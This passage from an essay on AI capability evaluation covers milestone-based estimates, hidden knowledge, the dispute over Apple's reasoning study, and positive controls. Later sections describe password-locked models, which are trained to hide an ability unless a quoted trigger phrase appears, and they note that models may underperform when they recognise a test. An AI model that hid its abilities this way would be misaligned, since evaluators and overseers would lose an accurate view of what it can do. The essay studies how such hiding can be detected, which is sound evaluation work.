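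The method can also lower the upper bound when one step never succeeds. If all 100 attempts at the final step failed, the upper bound on its success rate would be 2.95%. If the other two rates are treated as exact, the bound for the whole task would be 0.15%, and 149 failures at the final step instead of 100 would bring it below 0.10%. Testing only complete attempts would take 2,920 failures to do the same.

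This saving holds only if the model has no other way to complete the task. If the model could recover the password in 0.2% of attempts by guessing a default password, it would exceed the threshold without reaching any of the milestones.

The result also depends on the starting point, which can be a human-written solution to the earlier steps or a state the model reached itself. A clean human solution may make the next step easier than it would be in a real attempt, or harder if it differs from how the model would have done the earlier steps.

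Other researchers later tested the method on ten small tasks involving programming, logic and arithmetic, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if the model completed every milestone in order, the estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks. On the tenth, the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 1%. Starting the second step of that task from a human-written solution raised the estimate about fortyfold, to 4.3%.

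All ten estimates were too low when any run that reached the right final answer counted as a success, as it would for a user. For seven tasks, the measured success rate was above the upper limit of the interval. The method estimated 39% for a task the model completed 79% of the time, and 0.1% for one it completed 3% of the time. The model sometimes skipped a step, guessed an intermediate answer or found its own route. In one problem about running speeds, it worked in marathons per hour, while the milestones were in kilometres per hour.

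These errors all make the model look less capable, so they are especially harmful to a claim that it lacks a capability. The method is more reliable for tasks with only one plausible route, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, where the model has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. Few dangerous tasks are this rigid, and a more capable model is likely to find more ways around the milestones.

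### Measuring how much help the model needs

If the model makes no progress on a milestone, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. Each time the model acts, it produces N possible continuations, which software sorts from most to least probable. The expert takes the first one that seems likely to make progress. Choosing the continuation in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is equivalent to counting it as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

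If the expert chooses the first, third and first continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2.1%. This method can find an action that the model would almost never choose by itself, and it works for tasks without clear milestones. But the formula halves the estimate even when the model's first choice is right, so a model that needed no help on a task with 20 easy steps would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

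The researchers who tested milestones found this problem. On a task that only required the model to submit 1 and then keep doubling it, the model succeeded 96% of the time, but expert choice gave an estimate of 0.4%. All ten estimates were below the measured success rates, most of them far below. The estimates were averages of only three runs per task, with ten continuations at each step. The researchers left out runs in which the expert could not get the model to finish, and including them would have lowered the averages further.

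They suggested counting how many of the ten continuations would make progress at each step and multiplying those shares instead. This gave 98% for the doubling task and was usually much closer to the actual success rate, but it still gave 24% for a task that the model completed 58% of the time. The method assumes that the expert can tell which continuations would eventually fail, which is hard when the model corrects its own mistakes. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 20% or more, so the tests provide little evidence about the rare successes these methods are supposed to measure.

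If both methods fail, Phuong and colleagues calculate the probability that the model would produce a particular human-written solution word for word. This probability is a lower bound on the success rate because the model could solve the task in many other ways. It therefore cannot support a claim that the success rate is low.

### Knowledge the model never expresses

All the methods above rely on what a model writes, but a model may have knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who manufactured a vehicle or wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and also collected each model's single most likely answer.

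They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Some scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states from other questions.

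The internal score measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on outputs, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In one example, the question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 attempts, it occasionally answered "Volvo" but never produced the full name "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

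In more extreme cases, the model never produced a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list, and in 9% of questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer the model had given. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model to assign the correct answer a probability below 1%. Some of these rankings could be luck, particularly if the model had given only a few different wrong answers.

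For these questions, 1,000 failures are good evidence that the model produces the answer at most 0.3% of the time with that prompt and those settings, but poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The study used only one wording per question, so another prompt might have elicited some of the missing answers. A user could also list plausible answers and ask the model to judge them. The "True" score generally did better than the probability of writing the answer, which suggests that this would sometimes work.

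However, recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it. A model that can pick out the right password from a list may be useless to an attacker who doesn't have the list. Hidden knowledge counts as a capability only if someone could realistically get it out of the model. The study also tested fairly small models on short facts, so it does not show that a model which fails at a long cyberattack has hidden knowledge of how to carry it out.

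### Choosing among the methods

Each method replaces some of the missing attempts with assumptions that the evaluator has to defend:

| Method | What the evaluator must assume | What it provides when no complete attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts | The attempts are independent and resemble those in the claim | An upper bound |
| Fitting a spread of success rates | The fitted shape holds for rates too low to observe | A forecast of zero, unless other tasks have successes |
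| Multiplying milestones | Every solution follows the chosen steps, and the starting points are typical | An estimate or upper bound, often too low |
| Expert choice | The expert recognises progress, and the formula matches real probabilities | A measure of help, with no reliable success rate |
| Internal classifier | A correct ranking reflects knowledge that someone could use | A sign of hidden knowledge, but no success rate |

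The indirect methods are more useful for challenging a claim that a capability is absent than for supporting one. If the model completes every milestone some of the time, it may fail the whole task only because it has to do everything in one run, and a better scaffold or a user who saves its progress could fix that. If a classifier finds the right answer in the model's hidden states, another prompt or some fine-tuning may get the model to output it. A milestone the model never completes, or a classifier that finds no answer, is weaker evidence, because the model may be able to do the task another way or may store the answer in a form the classifier cannot read.

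Milestones can also show whether the model failed at the skill the claim is about. In the Cooling Tower exercise, AISI could have started some of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts beyond the IT network where it got stuck, to test its ability to attack the industrial equipment without having to estimate how often it could complete the whole exercise. The password evaluator could likewise give the model the location of the vulnerable service. If the model then recovered the password, the evaluator would know that the 300 failures came from the search for the service, and could work on that step before making thousands more attempts.

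## Telling the evaluator's limits from the model's

The 300 password failures may be unrelated to the model's skill. The planted flaw on the server might not work, the scoring program might reject the right password because of a stray space, or the token budget might end every attempt just before the last step. Each of these is an evaluator limit, a cause of failure in the test, its scoring or its elicitation rather than in the model. More attempts do not correct for these limits. Even a perfect model would fail 3,000 times on a broken server, and the calculated upper bound on its success rate would still drop to 0.1%.

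An evaluator can check for such causes in the order below. The first two checks need no new attempts, and the evaluator can usually tell from existing logs whether the next three are worth pursuing. Building a new scaffold comes last because it takes the most work and cannot help with an unsolvable item.

| Check | What to change | Points to the evaluator | Points to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
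| Is the item solvable? | Have a person or program solve it under the same rules | Nobody can solve it | A known solution works |
| Is the scoring right? | Score correct answers written in different ways, and reread failures by hand | The scorer rejects correct answers | The failures contain real mistakes |
| Did the model understand the format? | Set an easy task in the same format | The model fails that too | It passes the easy task and fails the hard one |
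| Did it refuse? | Reword the request to remove the reason for refusing | It tries and succeeds | It tries and fails |
| Did it run out of tokens, time or tools? | Raise the limit or supply the tool | It succeeds more often | The success rate stays flat |
| Would another scaffold help? | Split the task, or add memory, checks or retries | It succeeds more often | Several good scaffolds fail at the same step |

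A result in the last column rules out one explanation, and the evaluator moves on to the next row.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A 2025 dispute involved nearly all of these checks. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

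The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response. A simulator checked every move, and a response failed if it contained any illegal move.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

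Lawsen (2025) replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came mainly from the test's design.

### Impossible items

Lawsen's best point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The original study kept the boat at three seats while raising the number of pairs above five, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat. The simulator therefore failed every response to these puzzles. Lawsen adds that the models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but quotes no response in which a model did so.

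Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version. They pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and that the first mistake came as early as move 4.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave only solvable crossings to a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials of each. The model had trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work, but it reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. The 100-pair crossing is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs over one at a time, repeating the same two moves until everyone has crossed in 197 trips.

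Its success with three pairs in a two-seat boat matters more because the models Apple tested had failed on that puzzle. Their failure was therefore probably a weakness of those models and not of reasoning models in general.

For the password task, the evaluator should ask a security tester to recover the password with the same tools the model had. If the tester fails, the task may still be solvable, but the evaluator has no good reason to count the model's failures on it as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

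### Faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and software scores each answer by running tests on the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found many faulty items.

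Faulty items make up more of the failures as models improve. Suppose nobody can pass 5% of the items on a benchmark. For a model that solves half of the sound items, the faulty ones account for about 10% of its failures. For a model that solves 95% of the sound items, they account for just over half. An evaluator who studies a strong model's last few failures should therefore suspect the test first. (The SWE-bench Verified audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores.)

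The evaluator needs to score correct answers in other forms as well as the official solution, because a faulty test may accept the official solution and reject every other correct one. Some of the scoring methods that Hua and colleagues tested often rejected correct answers in other forms.

Apple's simulator had no comparable fault, but Lawsen found a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring. The Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding a valid sequence is easy for a computer, but finding the shortest can be extremely hard, so a model that followed the instructions may have worked on a harder problem than the one the study scored. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum". Running both prompts on the same puzzles would show whether the wording affected the results.

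### Format and refusal

Changing only the format of a question can change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological tests on language models, describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences.

A quick check is to include an easy item in the same format. The password evaluator could leave the password in an unprotected file and see whether the model finds it and reports it properly. Apple's study included such a check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, so it could evidently follow the rules and write down moves.

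Shojaee and colleagues also analysed only responses that followed the requested format. This keeps formatting errors out of the results, but readers then need to know how many responses remain. They report 25 responses per model at each puzzle size, but also 18.2% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 with eight disks, which no whole number of correct responses out of 25 can produce.

A badly formatted answer may also be a sign of bad reasoning. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model for single Tower of Hanoi moves and found that malformed and very long responses were more likely to be wrong. Discarding these responses instead of repairing them helped. An evaluator should therefore read the malformed answers before blaming the format.

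Refusals can be partial. Lawsen cites a model that started listing the moves and then wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A scorer would count this as a failure, though it is weak evidence that the model couldn't have finished. The evaluator can tell the model that the full list is necessary and that there is room for it. If the model then writes a full list that includes illegal moves, the refusal was not the main problem.

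Stopping early doesn't explain most of Apple's results. With eight disks, the first incorrect move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Ending a list too soon would leave it incomplete but wouldn't introduce a wrong move.

### Running out of tokens

Lawsen's other main objection was that the answers were too long for the token limit. At the reply's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the final list would need:

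| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The objection holds for 13 or more disks, and Apple's revised paper leaves those cases out. The 12-disk results are doubtful too, because the prompt required models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, and one draft plus the final answer would exceed the budget. But with eight disks, where accuracy collapsed, the list takes up only a small part of the budget.

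Lawsen first assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks. After commenters objected, Lawsen accepted in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and attributed it instead to models stopping too soon because they underestimate how much room they have.

If length were the cause, shorter answers should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position with each request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. They concluded that the models have a reasoning weakness as well as an output limit. That conclusion is premature, because a mistake in any request still ended the trial, so small errors could add up over the 255 moves that eight disks require, as they could in one long answer. Ten failures in a row are also compatible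 with a success rate of up to 26%.

Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models' accuracy was "very high" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for a firm result. Lawsen describes these as the same models Apple tested, but of the four named in the reply, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's study.

The program shows that a model knows the algorithm, which is a standard textbook exercise. It doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps itself, which Apple tested by putting the algorithm in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning. That is reasonable, provided the claim includes the words "without tools", because for a user who can run code, a model that writes the program has solved the puzzle.

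Researchers can also avoid the problem when they choose test puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks.

Suppose 40 of the 300 attempts in the password evaluation ended at the limit of one million tokens. The claim specified that limit, so all 300 still count as failures. For a claim about a larger budget, those 40 attempts are unfinished, and the evaluator should extend them because the longest attempts may be the closest to success.

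### Trying another scaffold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation for the collapse. At each step of a long repetitive task, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter. They propose that small errors in this process accumulate until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of ways to go wrong, q. When q is 2, it simplifies to

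accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. A plot of these numbers would look like a sudden collapse, although nothing about the model changes.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple rule for every move and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell much as it had in Apple's study, and the formula fitted well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt made the model use one fixed method.

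A good fit is only moderate evidence for the explanation, since other causes could produce a similar curve. But the explanation also suggested that labeling each digit would help the model find it. On multiplication, this made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain prompt.

If accumulated errors are the problem, a scaffold that corrects each error before the next move should solve it. Meyerson and colleagues built one around GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move. The software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winner is correct with probability

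1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no voting, the model would have practically no chance of solving 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Requiring each move to win by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring three raises it to 99.9%. The researchers required three, and the system made every move correctly.

This result refutes a claim that such models cannot be used to solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but not a claim about what they can do in a single, unaided answer. The scaffold also contributed to the result, because people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator has to ask whether a user could supply as much, and a user who can already break the attack into a thousand simple steps may not need the model.

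A bad scaffold can also hide an ability. Gemini did worse when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies take turns than when it worked alone. The pair began to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without end.

The choice of harness can also change the score on a whole benchmark. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with the standard harness an evaluator uses for every model, and 95% with one that better manages what the model keeps in its context. The second harness recovers 35 of the 40 points missing from the first score, so most of that shortfall was not a limit of the model.

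The 60% figure is fairer for comparing models because every model had the same harness. But a claim that a model lacks a capability requires testing it with the best harness a user could realistically have, even if no other model gets the same one.

### Which findings survived

| Original finding | Later evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | The puzzles were impossible | Nothing |
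| They fail the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks | The answer exceeds the token budget | Nothing |
| They collapse at around eight disks | The answer fits easily, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about the same size | The finding holds for those models without tools or error correction |
| They fail River Crossing with three pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded | The finding holds only for the models Apple tested |
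| Supplying the algorithm does not help | Raju and Netrapalli saw the same decline, but Meyerson and colleagues got perfect results one move at a time | The finding holds for long answers in one response |
| Models think less as they approach collapse | Gemini 2.5 Pro did so when working alone, but not in the two-copy dialogue | The observation holds, but its cause is unclear |

The broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning does not follow from the remaining findings, which are consistent with models that know what to do but make too many mistakes over a long answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on its Blocks World tasks, and that 3.0 Pro's thinking grows in proportion to the length of the plan. These tasks are not exactly Apple's puzzles, so the comparison is loose, but the results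 show no sign of a barrier common to all reasoning models.

Critics of the study often claimed too much as well. Including impossible crossings was a serious mistake, but it had nothing to do with the failures on eight disks.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a child or an animal lacks an ability or merely fails the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies their distinction between performance and competence to machines. He argues for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines face similar constraints. For example, image-recognition systems sometimes confidently label a picture that looks like noise to people. But the systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say that they see nothing. In experiments where people chose from a set of labels, they often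 picked the machine's answer.

A fair comparison between people and models on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi would have people write out all 255 moves without touching a disk or checking a drawing. Many people who understand the puzzle would make a mistake.

In *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared tests of the same abilities with higher and lower task demands. A task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In some tests, models either had to produce an answer or only had to choose between given answers. In others, the researchers either asked the model for a judgement about language or read the probabilities it assigned to the words. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A test with high task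 demands can therefore make an ability seem to appear only in large models when smaller ones already have it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, describe two ways human-centred thinking can mislead evaluators. Evaluators may overlook obstacles that would not hinder a person, such as a limit on output, or they may dismiss a model's success because it solved the problem differently from how a person would.

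Lin is more worried about claiming too much. A model may do well on a psychological test because the questions were in its training data, or produce the expected answer through a process unlike the one the test is meant to measure. Whether this matters depends on the claim. The process is irrelevant to a claim about what users could do with a model, since a model that recovers passwords by a method unlike a human's still recovers them. But a score alone cannot settle whether a model reasons or only appears to, because that depends on the process.

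Lin also draws on a theory of measurement in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. For the password task, zero successes are therefore informative only if a capable model would have scored above zero. The evaluator can check this with a positive control.

### When excuses become untestable

All these checks raise the same problem as Gwern's maxim, because there is always another prompt, budget or scaffold to try. The philosopher Karl Popper warned against rescuing a theory with extra assumptions that make it harder to test, and a defender of a model can do this too. In the Apple dispute, when the token limit turned out not to explain the collapse at eight disks, Lawsen proposed that models stop as if they had reached a limit when they had not.

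The best reply is that an excuse for a model's failure counts only if it implies that a change someone can try would improve the result. By this standard, most of the excuses in the dispute were legitimate, though several turned out to be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when the answer was split into parts. Some critics blamed the randomness of sampling, so Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Accumulated errors were a better explanation, because correcting them move by move led to success. Someone could also test the imagined limit by telling the model how many tokens it has left and seeing whether the wrong moves disappear.

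Once a fair trial has shown that a change does not help a model with a task, no one should blame the model's failure at that task on the lack of that change without a new reason. Some excuses predict nothing, such as "the model could do it if someone asked in the right way". Such an excuse does not undermine a claim limited to stated conditions. It does undermine a claim that no feasible elicitation would work, but sampling could not have supported that claim.

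Evaluators and critics can still disagree about how much effort is reasonable. If a critic of the password evaluation suggests a larger token budget for 20 attempts, the evaluator should try it. If the critic suggests a month of work on a new scaffold, the evaluator may reasonably decline, but must then list that scaffold among the untested conditions. It is best to agree on the changes and the budget before the results are in. Otherwise, a developer who wants to release the model can stop looking for faults in the test as soon as the model fails, while a critic can keep looking until the model succeeds.

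## Checking that the test would have found the capability

Running a test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, can settle much of the disagreement about whether the test was good enough. If the control succeeds, another model's failures are some evidence that it lacks the capability. If the control also fails 300 times, the other model's 300 password failures don't show that it lacks the capability, because a capable model would have failed too.

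### What one failure is worth

The value of a failure depends on two rates. The detection rate, q1, is the probability that the test registers a success when the model has the capability. The false-positive rate, q0, is the probability that it registers a success when the model does not. Kaur gives the evidence from one failed trial, in bits, as

|log2((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))|

Each bit doubles the odds that the capability is absent. A trial can be a single attempt or a whole campaign by skilled testers, as long as both rates refer to the same unit.

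| Detection rate (q1) | False-positive rate (q0) | A failure favours absence by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 to 1 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 to 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show the earlier comparison of skilled campaigns in bits. Five failed campaigns at 0.9 against 0.85 provide 2.92 bits, less than a single failed campaign at 0.9 against 0.1. When both rates are 0.9, failures provide no evidence, so readers need both rates, not just how often a procedure succeeds on capable models.

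Kaur observes that developers routinely build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because doing so requires a model known to lack the capability. An evaluator who knows only an upper limit on q0 can use that limit in the formula to calculate the least evidence a failure could provide.

For the password task, q0 should be close to zero, since a model is unlikely to guess a long random password. The evaluator can check this by removing the planted flaw from a copy of the server and running a capable model on it. If the model still recovers the password, it has found a leak or another way in.

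### An imperfect test of the password model

The earlier 14% limit on the share of working prompts assumes that the test never misses a prompt that works. If 15 attempts with a working prompt produce a recorded success only 80% of the time, the chance of seeing no success on any of the 20 prompts is (1 − 0.8s)^20, where s is the share of prompts that work. Setting this chance to 5% raises the limit to about 17%.

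The new bound is the old one divided by the detection rate. A detection rate of 50% would give a bound of 28%, and a detection rate below 14% would give no bound. If the test recorded only 80% of successful attempts on the one server, the number of independent failures needed for the password claim would rise from 2,920 to about 3,650.

The 80% is an estimate. Suppose it comes from a control model that can recover the password with any of the 20 prompts, and the test recorded a success on 16 of them. The exact 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only 60%, which raises the upper bound on the share of prompts that work to 23%. This combines two 95% bounds, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. Even 20 detections out of 20 would give a lower bound of 86%, and showing a detection rate of at least 95% would take 59 detections in a row.

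Dividing by the detection rate also assumes that the test misses each working prompt independently, and a fault that affects the whole test is much worse. If there is a 20% chance that the scoring program rejects every correct password, even a perfect model would fail all 300 attempts at least 20% of the time. No number of further failures could then support a bound at 95% confidence, or favour absence by more than 5 to 1. Reducing the chance of such a fault to 4% would allow a bound of about 20% of prompts. A single successful run by a control rules out a scorer that rejects everything, and is one of the easiest checks to do.

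### Choosing a control

The easiest control is to run the test on a stronger model. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, recommends running the entire evaluation procedure on a reference model and checking that its score is reasonable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing the tested model's results on a few items with the developer's published scores. If the results are well below those scores, the provider may be running a degraded version of the model.

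A stronger model can make a test look more sensitive than it is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place models on a scale of danger and describe a test's sensitivity by a rate r at each point on the scale. If r is constant, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a danger threshold is

1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is how far past the threshold the model is. With r = 1, the test detects a model three units past the threshold 95% of the time, but a model a tenth of a unit past it less than 10% of the time. This is a theoretical model, and real tests need not follow its formula. But the problem it describes is real, because a strong model may succeed despite a confusing prompt or a poor tool that would defeat a weaker, still capable one. The best control is only just capable enough to matter.

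For the password claim, that means a model that succeeds in about 0.10% of attempts, which would take thousands of attempts to detect. A model that succeeds 5 or 10% of the time is more practical. The evaluator can check whether the test measures roughly that rate, and use the bounds for rare successes to allow for the difference between that rate and 0.10%.

Human experts can also serve as controls for the server and the scoring. But a tester doesn't need the prompt or scaffold to recover the password, so their success isn't evidence about how well those work. METR lists other obstacles that affect only the model, such as a website that blocks visitors who behave like bots, or a task that relies on background information people use without noticing.

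Evaluators also need to record who the experts were, how long they had and what they could look up. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and found that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences in performance reliably.

### Models with a hidden ability

To check whether elicitation would find an ability that a model has but doesn't normally display, researchers can deliberately hide an ability in a model and ask someone else to find it. Testing a stronger model or a person doesn't show this.

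In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a certain phrase and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. (The phrase is the "password" in the title and is unrelated to the password on the invented server.) In most of the experiments, the phrase was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. The training data also included wrong phrases, followed by weak answers, so that the models would respond only to the right one.

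The hidden abilities came from models with about 7 billion parameters, and the weak answers came mostly from Pythia-1B. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to restore the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the phrase, and used each model's score with the phrase as the ceiling.

| Task | Demonstrations | Effect of fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Solutions by GPT-4 | A few restored nearly all the performance |
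| Mathematics | Solutions by GPT-4 | A few restored nearly all the performance |
| Explaining errors in code | Reference explanations | A few helped greatly, but scores stayed well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Correct answers | Restoring most of the performance took a few hundred |

On the first three tasks, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

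The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models given demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of the ceiling, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests for dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities in Claude 3, an older model. Those tests used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem arises whenever a model may be better at a task than any available demonstrator.

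An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can recognise good answers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successes. In one version, the model answered 640 problems per round, and software kept the best 64 answers for further training. After 50 rounds, the model had regained most of its hidden ability to write code and explain errors. The method worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because it then produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A model that fails all 300 attempts at the password also gives the method no successes to train on.

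Prompting is harder to judge from these experiments. The phrase itself always unlocks the models, but an evaluator would be unlikely to guess it. On MMLU, the models learned to give weak answers even when the prompt included an example with the correct answer, so this common technique did not unlock them. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models poorly suited to testing cleverer prompts because they made no special effort to make the locks withstand such prompts.

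The locked abilities may also have been easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. The researchers had first trained the models to be good at the task, which probably kept the ability easy to recover. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on weak answers slightly improved performance, which should not happen with a secure lock. In a separate experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. These results are a reason to try fine-tuning, but an evaluator should not use their success rate as q1 for another model and task.

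The password evaluator can make a control that matches the claim. A colleague takes a model that can break into the server, locks it with a secret phrase, and gives it to the team that will do the elicitation. The team should have two days to work on prompts and no fine-tuning, as the claim allowed. Unlocking one model out of one is encouraging but gives a lower bound of only 5% on the detection rate. Unlocking five out of five would raise the lower bound to 55%. The locks should differ, because five copies with similar locks would mostly test the same trick.

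A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. If the control model does not underperform in this way, its detection rate overstates the chance of finding the capability in a model that does.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning may give a model an ability it did not have before, and so may a prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues consider it fair to test whether a model knows French by asking it to act as a professional translator, but not by putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt. Ten solved examples of password recovery are more like the request to act as a translator, while a complete course in computer security is more like the dictionary.

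A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have identical scores before fine-tuning, but the amount of training data each needs to improve can help tell them apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a few simplified models of learning. A single example may be enough for a model that already has several ways to respond and only needs to know which one the user wants, whereas a model that has to learn many separate things needs examples that cover them all.

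Suppose a task requires 50 separate facts and each training example contains one of them at random. Covering every fact would take about 225 examples on average. A model that performs well after training on five examples must have learned most of the facts earlier.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring this with excess description length (EDL), the amount of useful information that training adds to a model. Before training on each example, the evaluator records how unexpected the correct answer is to the model, in bits. The total for all n examples, minus what the fully trained model would need for n new examples, is the EDL:

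EDL = (sum of bits before each update) − n × (average bits per new example after training)

Two models could both start at 8 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after 100 examples, but have very different EDLs. If the first needs 8 bits for each of the first two answers and 1 bit for each of the other 98, its total is 114 bits and its EDL is 114 − 100, or 14 bits. If the second improves steadily, averaging 4.5 bits per answer, its total is 450 bits and its EDL is 350 bits. The second had far more to learn, even though the two have the same scores before and after training.

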